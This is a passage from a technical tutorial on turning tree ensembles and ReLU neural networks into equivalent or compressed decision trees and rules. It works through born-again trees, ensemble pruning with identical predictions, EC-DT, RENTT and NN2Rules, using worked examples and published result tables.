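The first two stumps share a threshold, so they can be merged into one that adds 0.3 when x is above 2. The third adds 0.3 when x is above 5. These two stumps sum to the same step function as the original three, which is 0 for x up to 2, 0.3 for x above 2 and up to 5, and 0.6 for x above 5.

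If a stump outputs a at or below its threshold and b above it, it equals a constant a plus a step of b − a at the threshold. The constants from all the stumps add up to one bias, so a model with several features is a bias plus one step function per feature. Each function needs only one step per distinct threshold, however many stumps the model has. This sum holds for every input, while LEURN's explainer adds up contributions along the path of one input.

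### A common grid of thresholds

In deeper trees, the effect of one test depends on the results of others, so we can't merge the trees feature by feature. But we can collect and sort all the thresholds that the trees use on each feature. These thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaf in every tree, so the ensemble gives them the same output.

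As an example, take a forest of three trees with equal votes. One approves a loan if income is above 50, another if savings are above 20, and the last if income is above 35 (all in thousands). Two thresholds on income and one on savings give six cells:

| | Savings at most 20 | Savings above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 35 | reject (no votes to approve) | reject (1 vote) |
| Income above 35, at most 50 | reject (1 vote) | approve (2 votes) |
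| Income above 50 | approve (2 votes) | approve (3 votes) |

The number of cells is the product, over all features, of (thresholds + 1), so it grows quickly. For example, nine thresholds on each of eight features give 100 million cells.

### One tree in place of a forest

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, search for the smallest single tree that predicts the same class as a forest for every possible input. "Smallest" can refer to the depth or to the number of leaves. Their method is a dynamic programme, which solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. Here, the smaller problems are boxes of neighbouring cells. If all cells in a box have the same class, the box needs only a leaf, so its depth is 0. Otherwise,

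depth(box) = 1 + the minimum, over all cuts, of max(depth(one part), depth(other part))

where each cut divides the box at one of the grid's thresholds.

In the loan example, the shallowest tree has a depth of 2. It first cuts at savings of 20, then requires an income above 35 from applicants with savings above 20 and an income above 50 from everyone else. Cutting first at an income of 35 gives a depth of 3, because the lower part is all "reject" but the upper part needs two more levels of tests. Cutting first at an income of 50 also gives a depth of 3.

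Different sequences of cuts can lead to the same box, so storing the answer for each box avoids computing it again. Still, the grid with 100 million cells contains about 84 trillion boxes. Vidal and colleagues can skip many of them because a box never needs a deeper tree than a larger box around it. If the part below a cut needs at least as much depth as the part above, moving the cut higher can't reduce the depth of the tree. The program can therefore find the best threshold on a feature by binary search, but only when the goal is to minimise depth.

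The method probably can't be made fast for every forest, because finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether clauses such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. For k clauses, Vidal and colleagues build k trees that each vote "true" when their clause holds, and add k − 1 trees that always vote "false". The forest then predicts "true" only when all k clauses hold. If the clauses can't all hold, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf that predicts "false", so finding the smallest equivalent tree would solve 3-SAT. The same construction shows that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

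They tested the method on forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three, after grouping the values of each continuous feature into ten levels. These are the results when minimising the number of leaves, averaged over ten runs per dataset:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest single tree | Time to find it | Leaves after further pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 0.01 seconds | 6 |
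| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 0.1 seconds | 11 |
| FICO | 47 | 39 | 0.2 seconds | 12 |
| Pima diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 seconds | 31 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 seconds | 14 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 minutes | 23 |

The single tree has fewer leaves than the forest on three datasets, but almost 15 times as many on breast cancer, where no smaller tree makes the same predictions. Such a tree is too large to read but may still be quick to run. The shallowest version for breast cancer needs at most 12.5 comparisons on average, whereas ten trees of depth three can need 30. This version took only 39 seconds to find, but has 2,279 leaves.

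The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that picks each cut by sampling 1,000 cells from the box. Before the algorithm creates a leaf, an integer programming solver proves that the forest assigns one class to the whole box, so the tree still matches the forest exactly. This version took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees had about 20% more leaves than the smallest possible trees.

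### Boxes with no training examples

Much of a born-again tree exists only to match the forest's predictions in regions of the feature space that contain no training examples. Some of these regions contain only impossible inputs, such as a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. The forest still makes predictions there, and they may change from one region to the next, so an exact copy needs splits to reproduce those changes.

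The further pruning in the table removes these splits. It checks each split, from the leaves upwards, for training examples on both sides. If one side has none, the other side's subtree replaces the split. On the breast cancer data, this reduces the tree from 890 leaves to 23.

The pruned tree's predictions can differ from the original's, because a new case that falls on a side of a split that was empty during training now gets the other side's prediction. On HTRU2, COMPAS and FICO, accuracy on new data stayed the same to three decimals. On breast cancer, it fell from 0.953 to 0.943, so at least 1% of the predictions must have changed.

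### Fewer trees with new weights

Instead of building one large tree, we can keep a smaller ensemble. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, leave each tree as it is and change only the weights of the trees. A tree with a weight of zero drops out. If α is the list of original weights and H(x; α) is the class that the ensemble predicts for input x, they look for new weights w, none of them negative, that

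minimise the number of nonzero weights in w, subject to H(x; w) = H(x; α) for every input x.

They call the result functionally identical to the original. In the loan forest, we can't remove any tree, because each one decides the outcome in some cell. But suppose the tree that tests for an income above 50 has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. That tree always outvotes the other two, so it gives the same class on its own as the whole forest does.

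Since nobody can list every input, the method alternates between two steps. It finds the fewest trees that reproduce the original predictions on a short list of inputs. Then it searches the whole input space for an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different class. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and starts again. On the weighted loan forest, this might go as follows:

| Applicant added to the list | Tree kept | Applicant who breaks the equality |
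|---|---|---|
| income 60, savings 30; and income 30, savings 10 | savings above 20 | income 60, savings 10 |
| income 60, savings 10 | income above 35 | income 40, savings 10 |
| income 40, savings 10 | income above 50 | none exists |

The first candidate, "savings above 20", is wrong for many applicants, but it agrees with the forest on both applicants listed at that point. If these two had been our test set, the measured fidelity would have been 100%. A test set checks only the cells its examples fall in, whereas the search covers every cell. In practice, many candidates agree with the forest on the listed examples but fail the full search. With 1,000 trees on the House-16H dataset, the method needed an average of 172 searches, and every search but the last found an input on which the candidate and the forest disagreed.

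For the first step, Emine and colleagues require the originally predicted class c to beat every other class c′ on each listed input:

Σ wₘ (hₘ(c, x) − hₘ(c′, x)) ≥ 1

Here hₘ(c, x) is tree m's score for class c, and the sum runs over all trees. Any positive number could replace the 1, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. Minimising the number of nonzero weights is slow, so a faster version minimises the sum of the weights instead, which also tends to set many of them to zero.

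The search in the second step picks one leaf from each tree and maximises the lead of a wrong class over the original one. A single input must be able to reach all the chosen leaves, so the search can't combine a leaf that requires an income above 50 with one that requires an income below 35. This is the same logic as the interval check, applied across trees. If no wrong class can take the lead, the two ensembles predict the same class on every input. The method always finishes because the grid has a finite number of cells.

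### How many trees this removes

Emine and colleagues tested the faster version on AdaBoost, a boosting method, using stumps. The table shows how many trees were left on six of their 11 datasets:

| Dataset | From 50 trees | From 200 trees | From 1,000 trees | Time for 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 minutes |
| FICO | 16 | 18 | 18 | 24 minutes |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 31 | 45 | 15 minutes |
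| HTRU2 | 9 | 40 | 99 | 5.2 hours |
| ELEC2 | 12 | 40 | 104 | 7.4 hours |
| House-16H | 35 | 86 | 151 | 7.5 hours |

Across all 11 datasets, an average of 79 of the 1,000 trees remained. The number of remaining trees stops growing at 13 for COMPAS and 18 for FICO, as we would expect from a sum of stumps. COMPAS has 12 yes-or-no features here, each with only one possible threshold, so any sum of stumps reduces to 12 steps and a bias. FICO has 17 such features.

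With 50 trees, the faster version found the smallest possible ensemble on 10 of the 11 datasets. On Ionosphere, it took about two minutes, while the version that minimises the number of trees directly took 75.

Deeper trees are much harder to remove. Of 200 XGBoost trees, 19% remained when each tree had one split, but 64% at a depth of three. On ELEC2, the faster version couldn't remove any of 50 trees of depth three, and the exact minimum was 46. A deeper tree treats many small regions differently, so it's more likely to affect the outcome somewhere.

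Emine and colleagues also ran three older pruning methods that don't guarantee identical predictions. When these methods kept the same number of trees from ensembles of 100, the best of the three matched the original ensemble's predictions on only 88% of test inputs.

### Keeping the probabilities

New weights preserve the predicted class but not the score used to choose it. In the weighted loan forest, an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 10 gets four fifths of the vote, but gets all of it when only one tree is left. This change matters if a lender uses the share of the vote as an estimated probability of repayment.

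McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) preserve the score as well in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*. They merge two trees, adding their weights, only if both trees give the same yes-or-no answer for every input. Adding the weights is the same calculation as adding 0.4 and −0.1 at a shared threshold, but for whole trees.

To avoid comparing every pair of trees, their program keeps a list of inputs on which no two of the distinct trees found so far give all the same answers. If a new tree gives the same answers as an earlier tree on the whole list, the program compares the two trees in full. It either finds that they are equal or finds an input on which they differ, which it adds to the list.

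The program then replaces each remaining tree with the smallest tree that gives the same answers. It writes the original tree as a table with one row per leaf. Each row records whether each of the tree's tests must be true, must be false or could be either for inputs that reach that leaf. A solver looks for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly, whether the "either" entries are true or false. Each leaf here is a yes or a no, so leaves with the same answer are interchangeable, and removing unneeded tests doesn't change the score.

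McTavish and colleagues applied this to AdaBoost ensembles of 100 trees with a depth of three:

| Dataset | Distinct trees | Leaves left |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 25% | 20% |
| Netherlands | 50% | 44% |
| FICO | 88% | 78% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 82% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 100% | 97% |

None of these took as long as a second. Tic-tac-toe had no duplicate trees, so its entire reduction came from making individual trees smaller.

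Their program also accounts for how thresholds on the same feature are related. Their earlier work treated "age above 30" and "age above 40" as unrelated yes-or-no questions, which allowed for people over 40 but not over 30. Ruling out these impossible combinations reduces the number of trees counted as distinct for COMPAS from 2,135 to 641.

The method can't yet handle trees whose leaves contain arbitrary numbers, as in XGBoost. It is also practical only for shallow trees, because finding the smallest version of a tree is NP-hard.

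### Giving up equality on unlikely inputs

Requiring identical predictions on every possible input can mean keeping trees that matter only for inputs that will never occur. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) gives examples of inputs on which Emine and colleagues' method must preserve the model's predictions. One, from the Adult census data, combined a preschool education with 13.5 years of schooling, and "never married" with the family role of wife. Another, from COMPAS, had both no prior offences and more than three.

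The COMPAS example arises because the dataset turns one number into several yes-or-no features. We could exclude it without losing exactness by treating these features as thresholds on the same number. The census example is harder to exclude, because doing so requires knowing which combinations of different features make sense.

PINE estimates from the data how common each combination of feature values is. It then requires the smaller ensemble to match the original's predictions only in a region that contains a new input with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. This probability holds only if new inputs come from the same population as the old ones. Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on XGBoost ensembles of 30 trees of depth two. On average across 12 datasets, requiring identical predictions everywhere removed 35% of the trees, while PINE removed 45% with α = 0.05 and 68% with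 α = 0.8.

At α = 0.8, the guarantee may cover as little as 20% of new inputs, but fidelity on test data still averaged 99.15%, and the lowest average for any dataset was 96.0%. Outside the guaranteed region, the only evidence of agreement is these test results, which are weaker than a guarantee.

Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, also exempt inputs where the original ensemble's top classes are nearly tied. A forest of 100 trees trained on FICO shrank to 58 trees when they required identical predictions everywhere, and to three when they exempted inputs where the winning class led by 0.1 or less. They argue that equally accurate models often give different predictions on such inputs, so matching the original there may preserve an arbitrary result. But FICO is a credit dataset, and applicants near the decision boundary are the ones for whom a small change in the model can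 determine whether they get a loan.

PACE can also add new trees before it removes any. It trains them on the listed inputs, emphasizing those that most restrict the choice of weights, so that one new tree can replace several old ones. When predictions had to match on every possible input, this roughly halved the number of trees left on COMPAS but made almost no difference on FICO. When some inputs were exempt, pruning alone reduced a forest of 100 trees for breast cancer to eight. Adding new trees first reduced it to three, all of them new, but took 21 minutes instead of eight seconds.

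Akkerman and colleagues also sped up the search for inputs on which the two ensembles disagree. Their solver stops at the first such input it finds, instead of looking for the one with the largest disagreement. Even in the least favourable setting they report for random forests, this reached full equality between the ensembles 37 times faster than the earlier search.

Methods that drop the guarantee of identical predictions can shrink much larger models. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) shrinks ensembles of 500 depth-seven trees, which have about 100,000 nodes, by a factor of more than 100 with little loss of accuracy. The smaller models save memory and computation, but they still contain hundreds of rules, so they aren't meant for people to read.

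## Ordinary networks with several inputs: exact trees whose rules mix features

In the x² network, every test compared the single input with a number. With two inputs, x and y, each neuron's sum on a given path has the form ax + by + c. This sum is zero along a line, usually slanted, so the test is an oblique rule. Otherwise the conversion to a tree works the same way. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree of this kind that gives the same output on every input. They say the remaining challenge is to find and store all its regions.

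### A plain network on the Half Moon data

Aytekin converted a network that separates the two crescents of the Half Moon dataset into a decision tree. The network has layers of 2, 2 and 1 neurons, uses leaky ReLU in the first two, and predicts class 1 when the last neuron's sum is positive. If we count that last check as a test, the full tree has five levels, 31 tests and 32 leaves. After cleaning, 15 tests and 16 leaves remain.

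Two of the tests can apply to any point:

- −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0
- −1.6x + 0.2y − 0.07 > 0

Their answers determine the next two sums, which the tree also compares with zero:

| First test | Second test | Third sum | Fourth sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.15x + 0.19y + 0.41 | 0.45x − 0.3y + 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.5x + 0.52y − 0.22 | −0.46x − 0.76y + 0.94 |
| yes | yes | −0.5x + 0.64y − 0.27 | 1.51x − y + 1.03 |
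| no | yes | none, predict class 0 | none |

For example, the point x = 1, y = −0.5 lies at the bottom of the lower crescent in the usual version of the dataset. The first sum is 0.22 and the second is −1.77, so the second row applies. The third and fourth sums are 0.02 and 0.86, both positive. The last test on this path is −2.72x − 3.53y + 2.77 > 0. The left side is 1.8, so the network predicts class 1.

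The point's cell is a four-sided region with corners near (0.01, 0.41), (0.05, 0.75), (0.94, 0.06) and (1.46, −0.98), so the range of x inside it depends on y. The fourth test is superseded because its line doesn't touch this region.

Aytekin draws several conclusions from a plot of the cells. Some cells are bounded and match the training data well, which Aytekin takes as a sign that the predictions there are reliable. Others are unbounded, and the model may extrapolate badly in them. Some contain no training data. These observations are useful, but they rely on a two-dimensional plot, and nobody can draw one that shows the cells for ten features.

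The tree has 13 different tests, two of which appear twice. Each test takes three numbers, so the tree needs 39 parameters, compared with 15 for the network. Aytekin reports that the tree uses 8.2 multiplications and additions on average and the network uses 25. The tree's figure seems to count two operations per test, but a test on two features takes two multiplications and two additions. Doubling the figure gives 16.4, which is still lower than the network's.

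### Finding redundant oblique tests

A test is redundant if every point that satisfies all the earlier inequalities on the path gets the same answer. With oblique tests, several earlier answers can together determine the outcome even when none does so alone.

Suppose a loan applicant has answered yes to two tests, with income in thousands:

- age + 2 × income above 120
- 2 × age + income above 120

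The next test, "age + income above 75", is redundant because the first two answers together imply it. Neither answer is enough alone, since a 20-year-old with an income of 52 passes the first test but fails this one, and a 55-year-old with an income of 15 passes the second but fails this one. Adding the two inequalities gives 3 × age + 3 × income above 240, so age + income must be above 80. A test for "age + income above 90" would not be redundant, because an applicant whose age and income are both 41 would fail it and one with 60 and 60 would pass.

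With many features and many earlier tests, a program can settle the question by solving a linear programme, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Here it would be

minimise age + income, subject to age + 2 × income ≥ 120 and 2 × age + income ≥ 120.

The minimum is 80, when age and income are both 40. Since that is above 75, the answer to the test is always yes. To check whether the answer is always no, we maximise the same sum. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently, but each check requires solving a new problem, with an inequality for every earlier test on the path. The interval check for univariate rules is a special case that needs only two comparisons.

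The same method explains the last row of the Half Moon table. We can reconstruct the missing sums because changing the second answer changes each sum by a fixed amount, whatever the first answer was. For the third sum, this amount is the difference between the "yes, yes" and "yes, no" rows, or −x + 0.12y − 0.05. Adding it to the third sum in the "no, no" row gives the missing third sum, −1.15x + 0.31y + 0.36. The missing fourth sum is likewise 2.42x − 0.54y + 0.14.

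The first two answers confine the point to a wedge whose lowest corner is near (0.16, 1.62). There, the third sum is never below 0.68 and the fourth is never above −0.35, so both tests are redundant. The last neuron subtracts about 3.2 times the third sum, adds about 0.7 times the fourth sum and has a bias of about −0.24. All three terms are negative, so the last test is redundant too. One leaf therefore replaces the seven tests in this branch of the full tree. Apart from noise, the crescents reach a height of only about 1, so this is probably one of the cells without training data.

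*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) shows in general that removing paths no input can follow doesn't change what such a tree computes. It uses a closely related form, the typed affine decision structure, which can also merge identical subtrees and store them only once.

### EC-DT: writing out every branch

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, published an algorithm for this conversion two years before Aytekin's paper. They call it EC-DT, for Exact-Convertible Decision Tree. It handles ReLU networks and gives the tree one level per hidden neuron, so each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to one activation pattern. For each leaf, the algorithm goes through the layers in order:

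1. Write down an inequality for every neuron in the layer, "sum > 0" if the neuron is on and "sum ≤ 0" if it is off.
2. Calculate the next layer's effective weights, with a slope of 0 for the neurons that are off.
3. After the last hidden layer, write down the formula for the output.

If the inequalities for a leaf contradict one another, the algorithm discards the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. Its tree has four leaves, one of them invalid. An invalid leaf also arises in a network with two hidden neurons that compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and an output that adds them after ReLU. The two differences can't both be positive, so one of the four patterns is impossible. This network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the introductory example in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023). The cleaned tree needs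 only the test x₁ − x₂ > 0, and returns x₁ − x₂ if it is true and x₂ − x₁ otherwise.

EC-DT builds the whole tree before it discards anything, so each extra neuron doubles the number of leaves it has to create.

Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five neurons. The extracted rules matched the network on 100% of the test inputs in every task. The average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282, and each rule had 9 to 11 conditions. Almost all of these conditions were oblique inequalities over all the features.

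Some of these rule sets seem too small to match the network on every possible input. The breast cancer data have 30 features, and five separate weighted sums of them can take all 32 combinations of signs, so a complete set would need at least 32 full-length rules. Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 11.4 rules, with 11 conditions each. They mention pruning the trees with the method used for C5, a standard learner of univariate trees, which probably removed branches that few or no examples reached. If so, the algorithm is exact, but the published rule sets are known to agree with the network only on the test data.

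They also offer a shorter, approximate version called Extended C-Net. It trains a C5 tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer, then rewrites that tree's thresholds as weighted sums of the original features. On data about forged banknotes, this reduced the average number of rules from 45.7 to 3.9, with a fidelity of 99.8%.

### RENTT: building only the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by building only the branches that a dataset reaches. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), passes the dataset through the network one layer at a time and records which activation patterns occur. It creates nodes for these patterns and calculates the effective weights for each. A dataset with 1,000 examples can't produce more than 1,000 complete patterns, however many neurons the network has.

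They compared the two algorithms on three classification datasets, increasing the number of hidden neurons, and fitted curves to the results:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time, with x hidden neurons | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 |
| Memory | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 |
| Estimated run-time for 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | about 10⁴⁹ years |
| Estimated memory for 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | more than 10²³ GB |

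According to these curves, doubling the number of neurons makes RENTT take about two and a half times as long and EC-DT about 500,000 times as long. The figures for 10,000 neurons are extrapolations. EC-DT ran out of memory on much smaller networks, and its running time actually grows exponentially, which no fixed power of x can describe. Much of the difference in time arises because EC-DT builds a branch for every pattern, while RENTT builds only the branches that the data reach.

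The full tree in Monke and colleagues' theory is an exact rewriting of the network, but the tree that RENTT builds is exact only for inputs whose patterns occurred in the data used to build it. An input with a new pattern reaches a node with no branch to follow, and the tree gives no prediction. RENTT can add the missing branch, but only by going back to the network's weights, so the network has to stay in memory. In the experiments, Monke and colleagues built the trees from the training and test data together, and the trees reproduced the networks' results on those data up to rounding. This agreement doesn't show how often new inputs will lack a branch, because the test data helped determine which branches were built.

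For small networks, with hidden layers of eight and four neurons, the trees had between 39 and 398 nodes, while the full tree would have 8,191. Even so, they contain redundant tests. The tree for the Iris dataset has 114 nodes, but a tree in which every test has two branches always has an odd number, so at least one test in the Iris tree must have only one branch. The tree for the network trained on the function |x| has 39 nodes, although one test and two formulas would be enough.

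The largest network had layers of 64 and 32 neurons and predicted forest type from 54 features. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 for each of the dataset's 581,012 examples. At that size, many branches probably cover only a few examples, and new inputs could often require branches that don't exist yet.

Monke and colleagues also derive the conversion for convolutional networks, which process images, but their code handles only fully connected networks and their experiments use tables of data. They warn that scaling problems may still arise on image tasks. For example, under their formulas, a layer that slides eight 3 × 3 filters over a small image of 28 × 28 pixels calculates 5,408 sums (26 × 26 × 8), each of which becomes a level of the tree. If the next layer keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, ranking the four values takes six comparisons per block, or 8,112 in total.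 For recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, the depth is also multiplied by the number of steps.

### Checking each branch before creating it

Monke and colleagues mention a stricter alternative of leaving out only the patterns that no input can produce. This would keep the tree exact for new inputs but take more time and memory. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, had already built such trees for small networks that score a few actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, and choose the one with the highest score.

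At each node, Chang and colleagues' algorithm looks for a hidden neuron whose sum could be positive for some inputs that reach the node and not for others. It creates a split only if linear programmes confirm that both cases are possible. Once it is settled whether each hidden neuron's sum is positive, the algorithm compares the actions' scores in the same way. When only one action can have the highest score, the node becomes a leaf. They prove that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every possible input.

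Their smallest example has inputs x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron outputs x₁ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the scores for the actions are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The first split is at x₁ = 0. Below it, the first action always has the highest score, so the node is a leaf. Above it, the first action has the highest score up to x₁ = 0.001 and the third does beyond that, so the tree needs a second split there. The tree has three leaves, and the second action never appears because its score is never the highest. Two of the leaves choose the first action, so we could delete the first split and keep only the one at x₁ = 0.001.

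We can use the limits in their proof to see how much this check saves in larger networks. In a plane, 32 lines create at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions. A second layer of 32 neurons can divide each of these into at most 529 again. The table compares this limit with the number of patterns in the full tree, for two of the controllers they tested:

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Patterns in the full tree | Most that can occur |
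|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 32 and 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 279,841 |
| CartPole | 4 | 8 and 8 | 65,536 | 26,569 |

In MountainCar, where the network drives a weak car up a hill using the car's position and velocity, at least 99.99999999999% of the patterns are impossible, and the algorithm never has to generate them. In CartPole, where the network balances a pole on a cart, the limit on possible patterns is only 59% lower than the full number. The limit grows polynomially with layer width, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs, so the saving shrinks quickly as features are added. With 30 features and layers of five neurons, the limit is no lower than the full number of patterns.

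Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers to a tree in under a minute. The trees were meant to help a program prove that a controller always reaches its goal from a given set of starting positions, not for people to read. Using the tree instead of the network made these proofs up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. For the network with one hidden neuron, proofs that covered the whole run at once became too slow beyond 38 time steps, compared with 64 for its tree.

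### From the tree to feature importance

Monke and colleagues do want to explain networks to people, but they conclude that the trees are too complex to understand because each test mixes features. They therefore use the formula at the leaf to calculate feature importance. For one input, a feature's contribution is its effective weight multiplied by its value. In the Half Moon example, the formula at the leaf was −2.72x − 3.53y + 2.77, so the point x = 1, y = −0.5 gives:

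| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x | −2.72 × 1 | −2.72 |
| y | −3.53 × (−0.5) | +1.77 |
| constant | | +2.77 |

The contributions add up to the network's score of 1.8 exactly. They also average such values over a cell or over the whole dataset.

We can explain a single prediction by running the network once and noting which neurons are on, which gives the same formula as the tree. The tree is more useful for grouping examples by cell, for instance to find cells with so few training examples that the network may be unreliable there.

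Monke and colleagues call their values the "ground truth" and report large differences from SHAP and other popular methods. The name is accurate for the effective weights, which are the network's true slopes within a cell. For example, when the network had learned 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, the method recovered a weight of 4 for x₁. But the contributions also depend on where each feature's scale starts. If we measured x from 1 instead of 0, the point's x-value would be 0 and its contribution would change from −2.72 to 0. The constant would fall by 2.72, so the prediction would stay the same.

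SHAP uses a different starting point. Villani and McBurney show that for a network, a feature's SHAP value is

effective weight × (value − reference value)

as long as every mixture of the input and the reference lies in the same cell. The two methods then use the same weight and differ only in what they compare the value with. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance has several meanings, and they trace part of the disagreement to the constant. For the network trained on |x|, the SHAP values matched theirs apart from a shift of 0.5. As in the comparison with LEURN, such a gap doesn't show that SHAP is wrong.

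Feature importance also leaves out the conditions that define the cell. Judging by the −2.72, lowering x would raise the score for class 1, but this holds only until the point crosses one of the slanted edges. At y = −0.5, that happens when x falls below about 0.96.

### Why univariate rules can't copy a slanted border

No finite set of univariate rules can exactly reproduce an oblique tree's slanted border. Suppose a network predicts class 1 whenever y is above x, with both features between 0 and 1. A univariate tree divides this square into a finite number of boxes and predicts one class in each. The diagonal has infinitely many points, so at least one box contains two of them, say (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4). That box also contains (0.3, 0.4), which is above the diagonal, and (0.4, 0.3), which is below it. The tree gives both points the same class, so it's wrong about one of them. The same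 argument works for any two points on the diagonal, however close together.

We can only make the error small. Divide the square into n columns of equal width, and in each column predict class 1 above the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The mislabelled area in a column consists of two triangles, each with a width and height of 1/(2n):

- The area of one triangle is ½ × 1/(2n) × 1/(2n) = 1/(8n²).
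- The two triangles in a column have an area of 1/(4n²).
- All n columns together have an area of 1/(4n).

An error of 1% therefore takes 25 columns, or 50 boxes, to replace a single oblique test. An error of 0.1% takes 250 columns.

The number grows much faster when the border depends on more features. Suppose the network predicts class 1 when the last feature is above the average of all the others. We now have to divide each of the other features into n parts, which gives n^(d−1) columns for d features. Averaging makes the error in each column somewhat smaller, so n can be lower, but the total still explodes:

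| Features in the weighted sum | Parts per feature for an error of 1% | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 17 | 289 |
| 4 | 14 | 2,744 |
| 10 | 8 | about 134 million |

Halving the error roughly doubles n, which multiplies the number of columns by about 2^(d−1), or 512 with ten features. LEURN avoids this problem only because its tests use single features from the start.

These figures assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Real data may leave wide gaps around the border, and then a few univariate rules can agree with the network on nearly every example. Nguyen and colleagues trained C5 trees to imitate their networks, which shows how much this varies:

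| Task | C5 rules | Conditions per C5 rule | C5 fidelity | EC-DT rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.95% | 13.5 |
| Breast cancer | 8.9 | 2.1 | 96.5% | 11.4 |
| Points inside or outside a circle | 38.7 | 1.9 | 97.5% | 13.4 |
| Driving sheep to a target | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% | 282 |

For the circle, all the points were deliberately placed close to the border, where a staircase approximation makes mistakes. In the sheep task, a network steers a sheepdog, and the right direction depends on how several distances compare. C5 needed almost four times as many rules as EC-DT and still disagreed with the network on 7% of inputs. For room occupancy, by contrast, two or three short rules reproduced almost all of the network's predictions, while EC-DT needed more than 13 rules with 11 conditions each.

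## NN2Rules: exact rules when the inputs are categories

A finite set of univariate rules can't reproduce a slanted border when the features vary continuously. This problem doesn't arise when every feature has only a few possible values. If tomatoes are red or yellow and come in three sizes, there are only six kinds. We could run a network on each kind and write a rule for its output, such as "if red and big, ripe". These six rules would match the network exactly, whatever activation functions it uses.

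*Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features* (Mereani and Howe, 2019) calculates rules directly from a network's outputs when the network has few yes-or-no features. For larger networks, it uses sampling, which gives approximate rules. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules derives rules from the weights instead, so one rule can cover many combinations of inputs. It works on two-class networks, and its rules are exact if the hidden neurons use ReLU.

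### Ripe and unripe tomatoes

Lal and Mithal illustrate the method with a small network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. Each colour and each size has its own input, which is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. "Colour is red" is therefore a univariate threshold rule, since it means that the input for red is above 0.5. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

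n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

probability of being ripe = σ(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Its output is above 50% exactly when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is above zero, so its curved shape doesn't affect the predicted class.

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size. We can therefore subtract a feature's smallest weight from all of that feature's weights and add it to the bias:

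n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

For a yellow tomato, neither sum can be above zero, so both neurons return 0. For a red one, both sums reduce to medium + big, which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The final sum is then 2·medium + 2·big − 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for yellow ones:

| Colour | Size | n₁ | n₂ | Final sum | Probability of being ripe |
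|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | small | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| red | medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| red | big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| yellow | any | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

The network's rules are "if red and medium, ripe" and "if red and big, ripe". Every other tomato is unripe.

### LINRULE and NEURONRULE

NN2Rules automates this calculation with two procedures. LINRULE handles the first layer. For each neuron, it looks for combinations of feature values that push the sum above zero:

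1. Subtract each feature's smallest weight, as above, so that no weight is negative. The new bias gives the total that the weights have to reach, which is 3 for n₁.
2. Choose a value for the first feature, starting with the one that has the largest weight.
3. If the total is already high enough, stop and record a rule. The other features can take any value, because their weights can't lower the total.
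4. If even the largest remaining weights couldn't make the total high enough, abandon this combination.
5. Otherwise, choose a value for the next feature and repeat the check.

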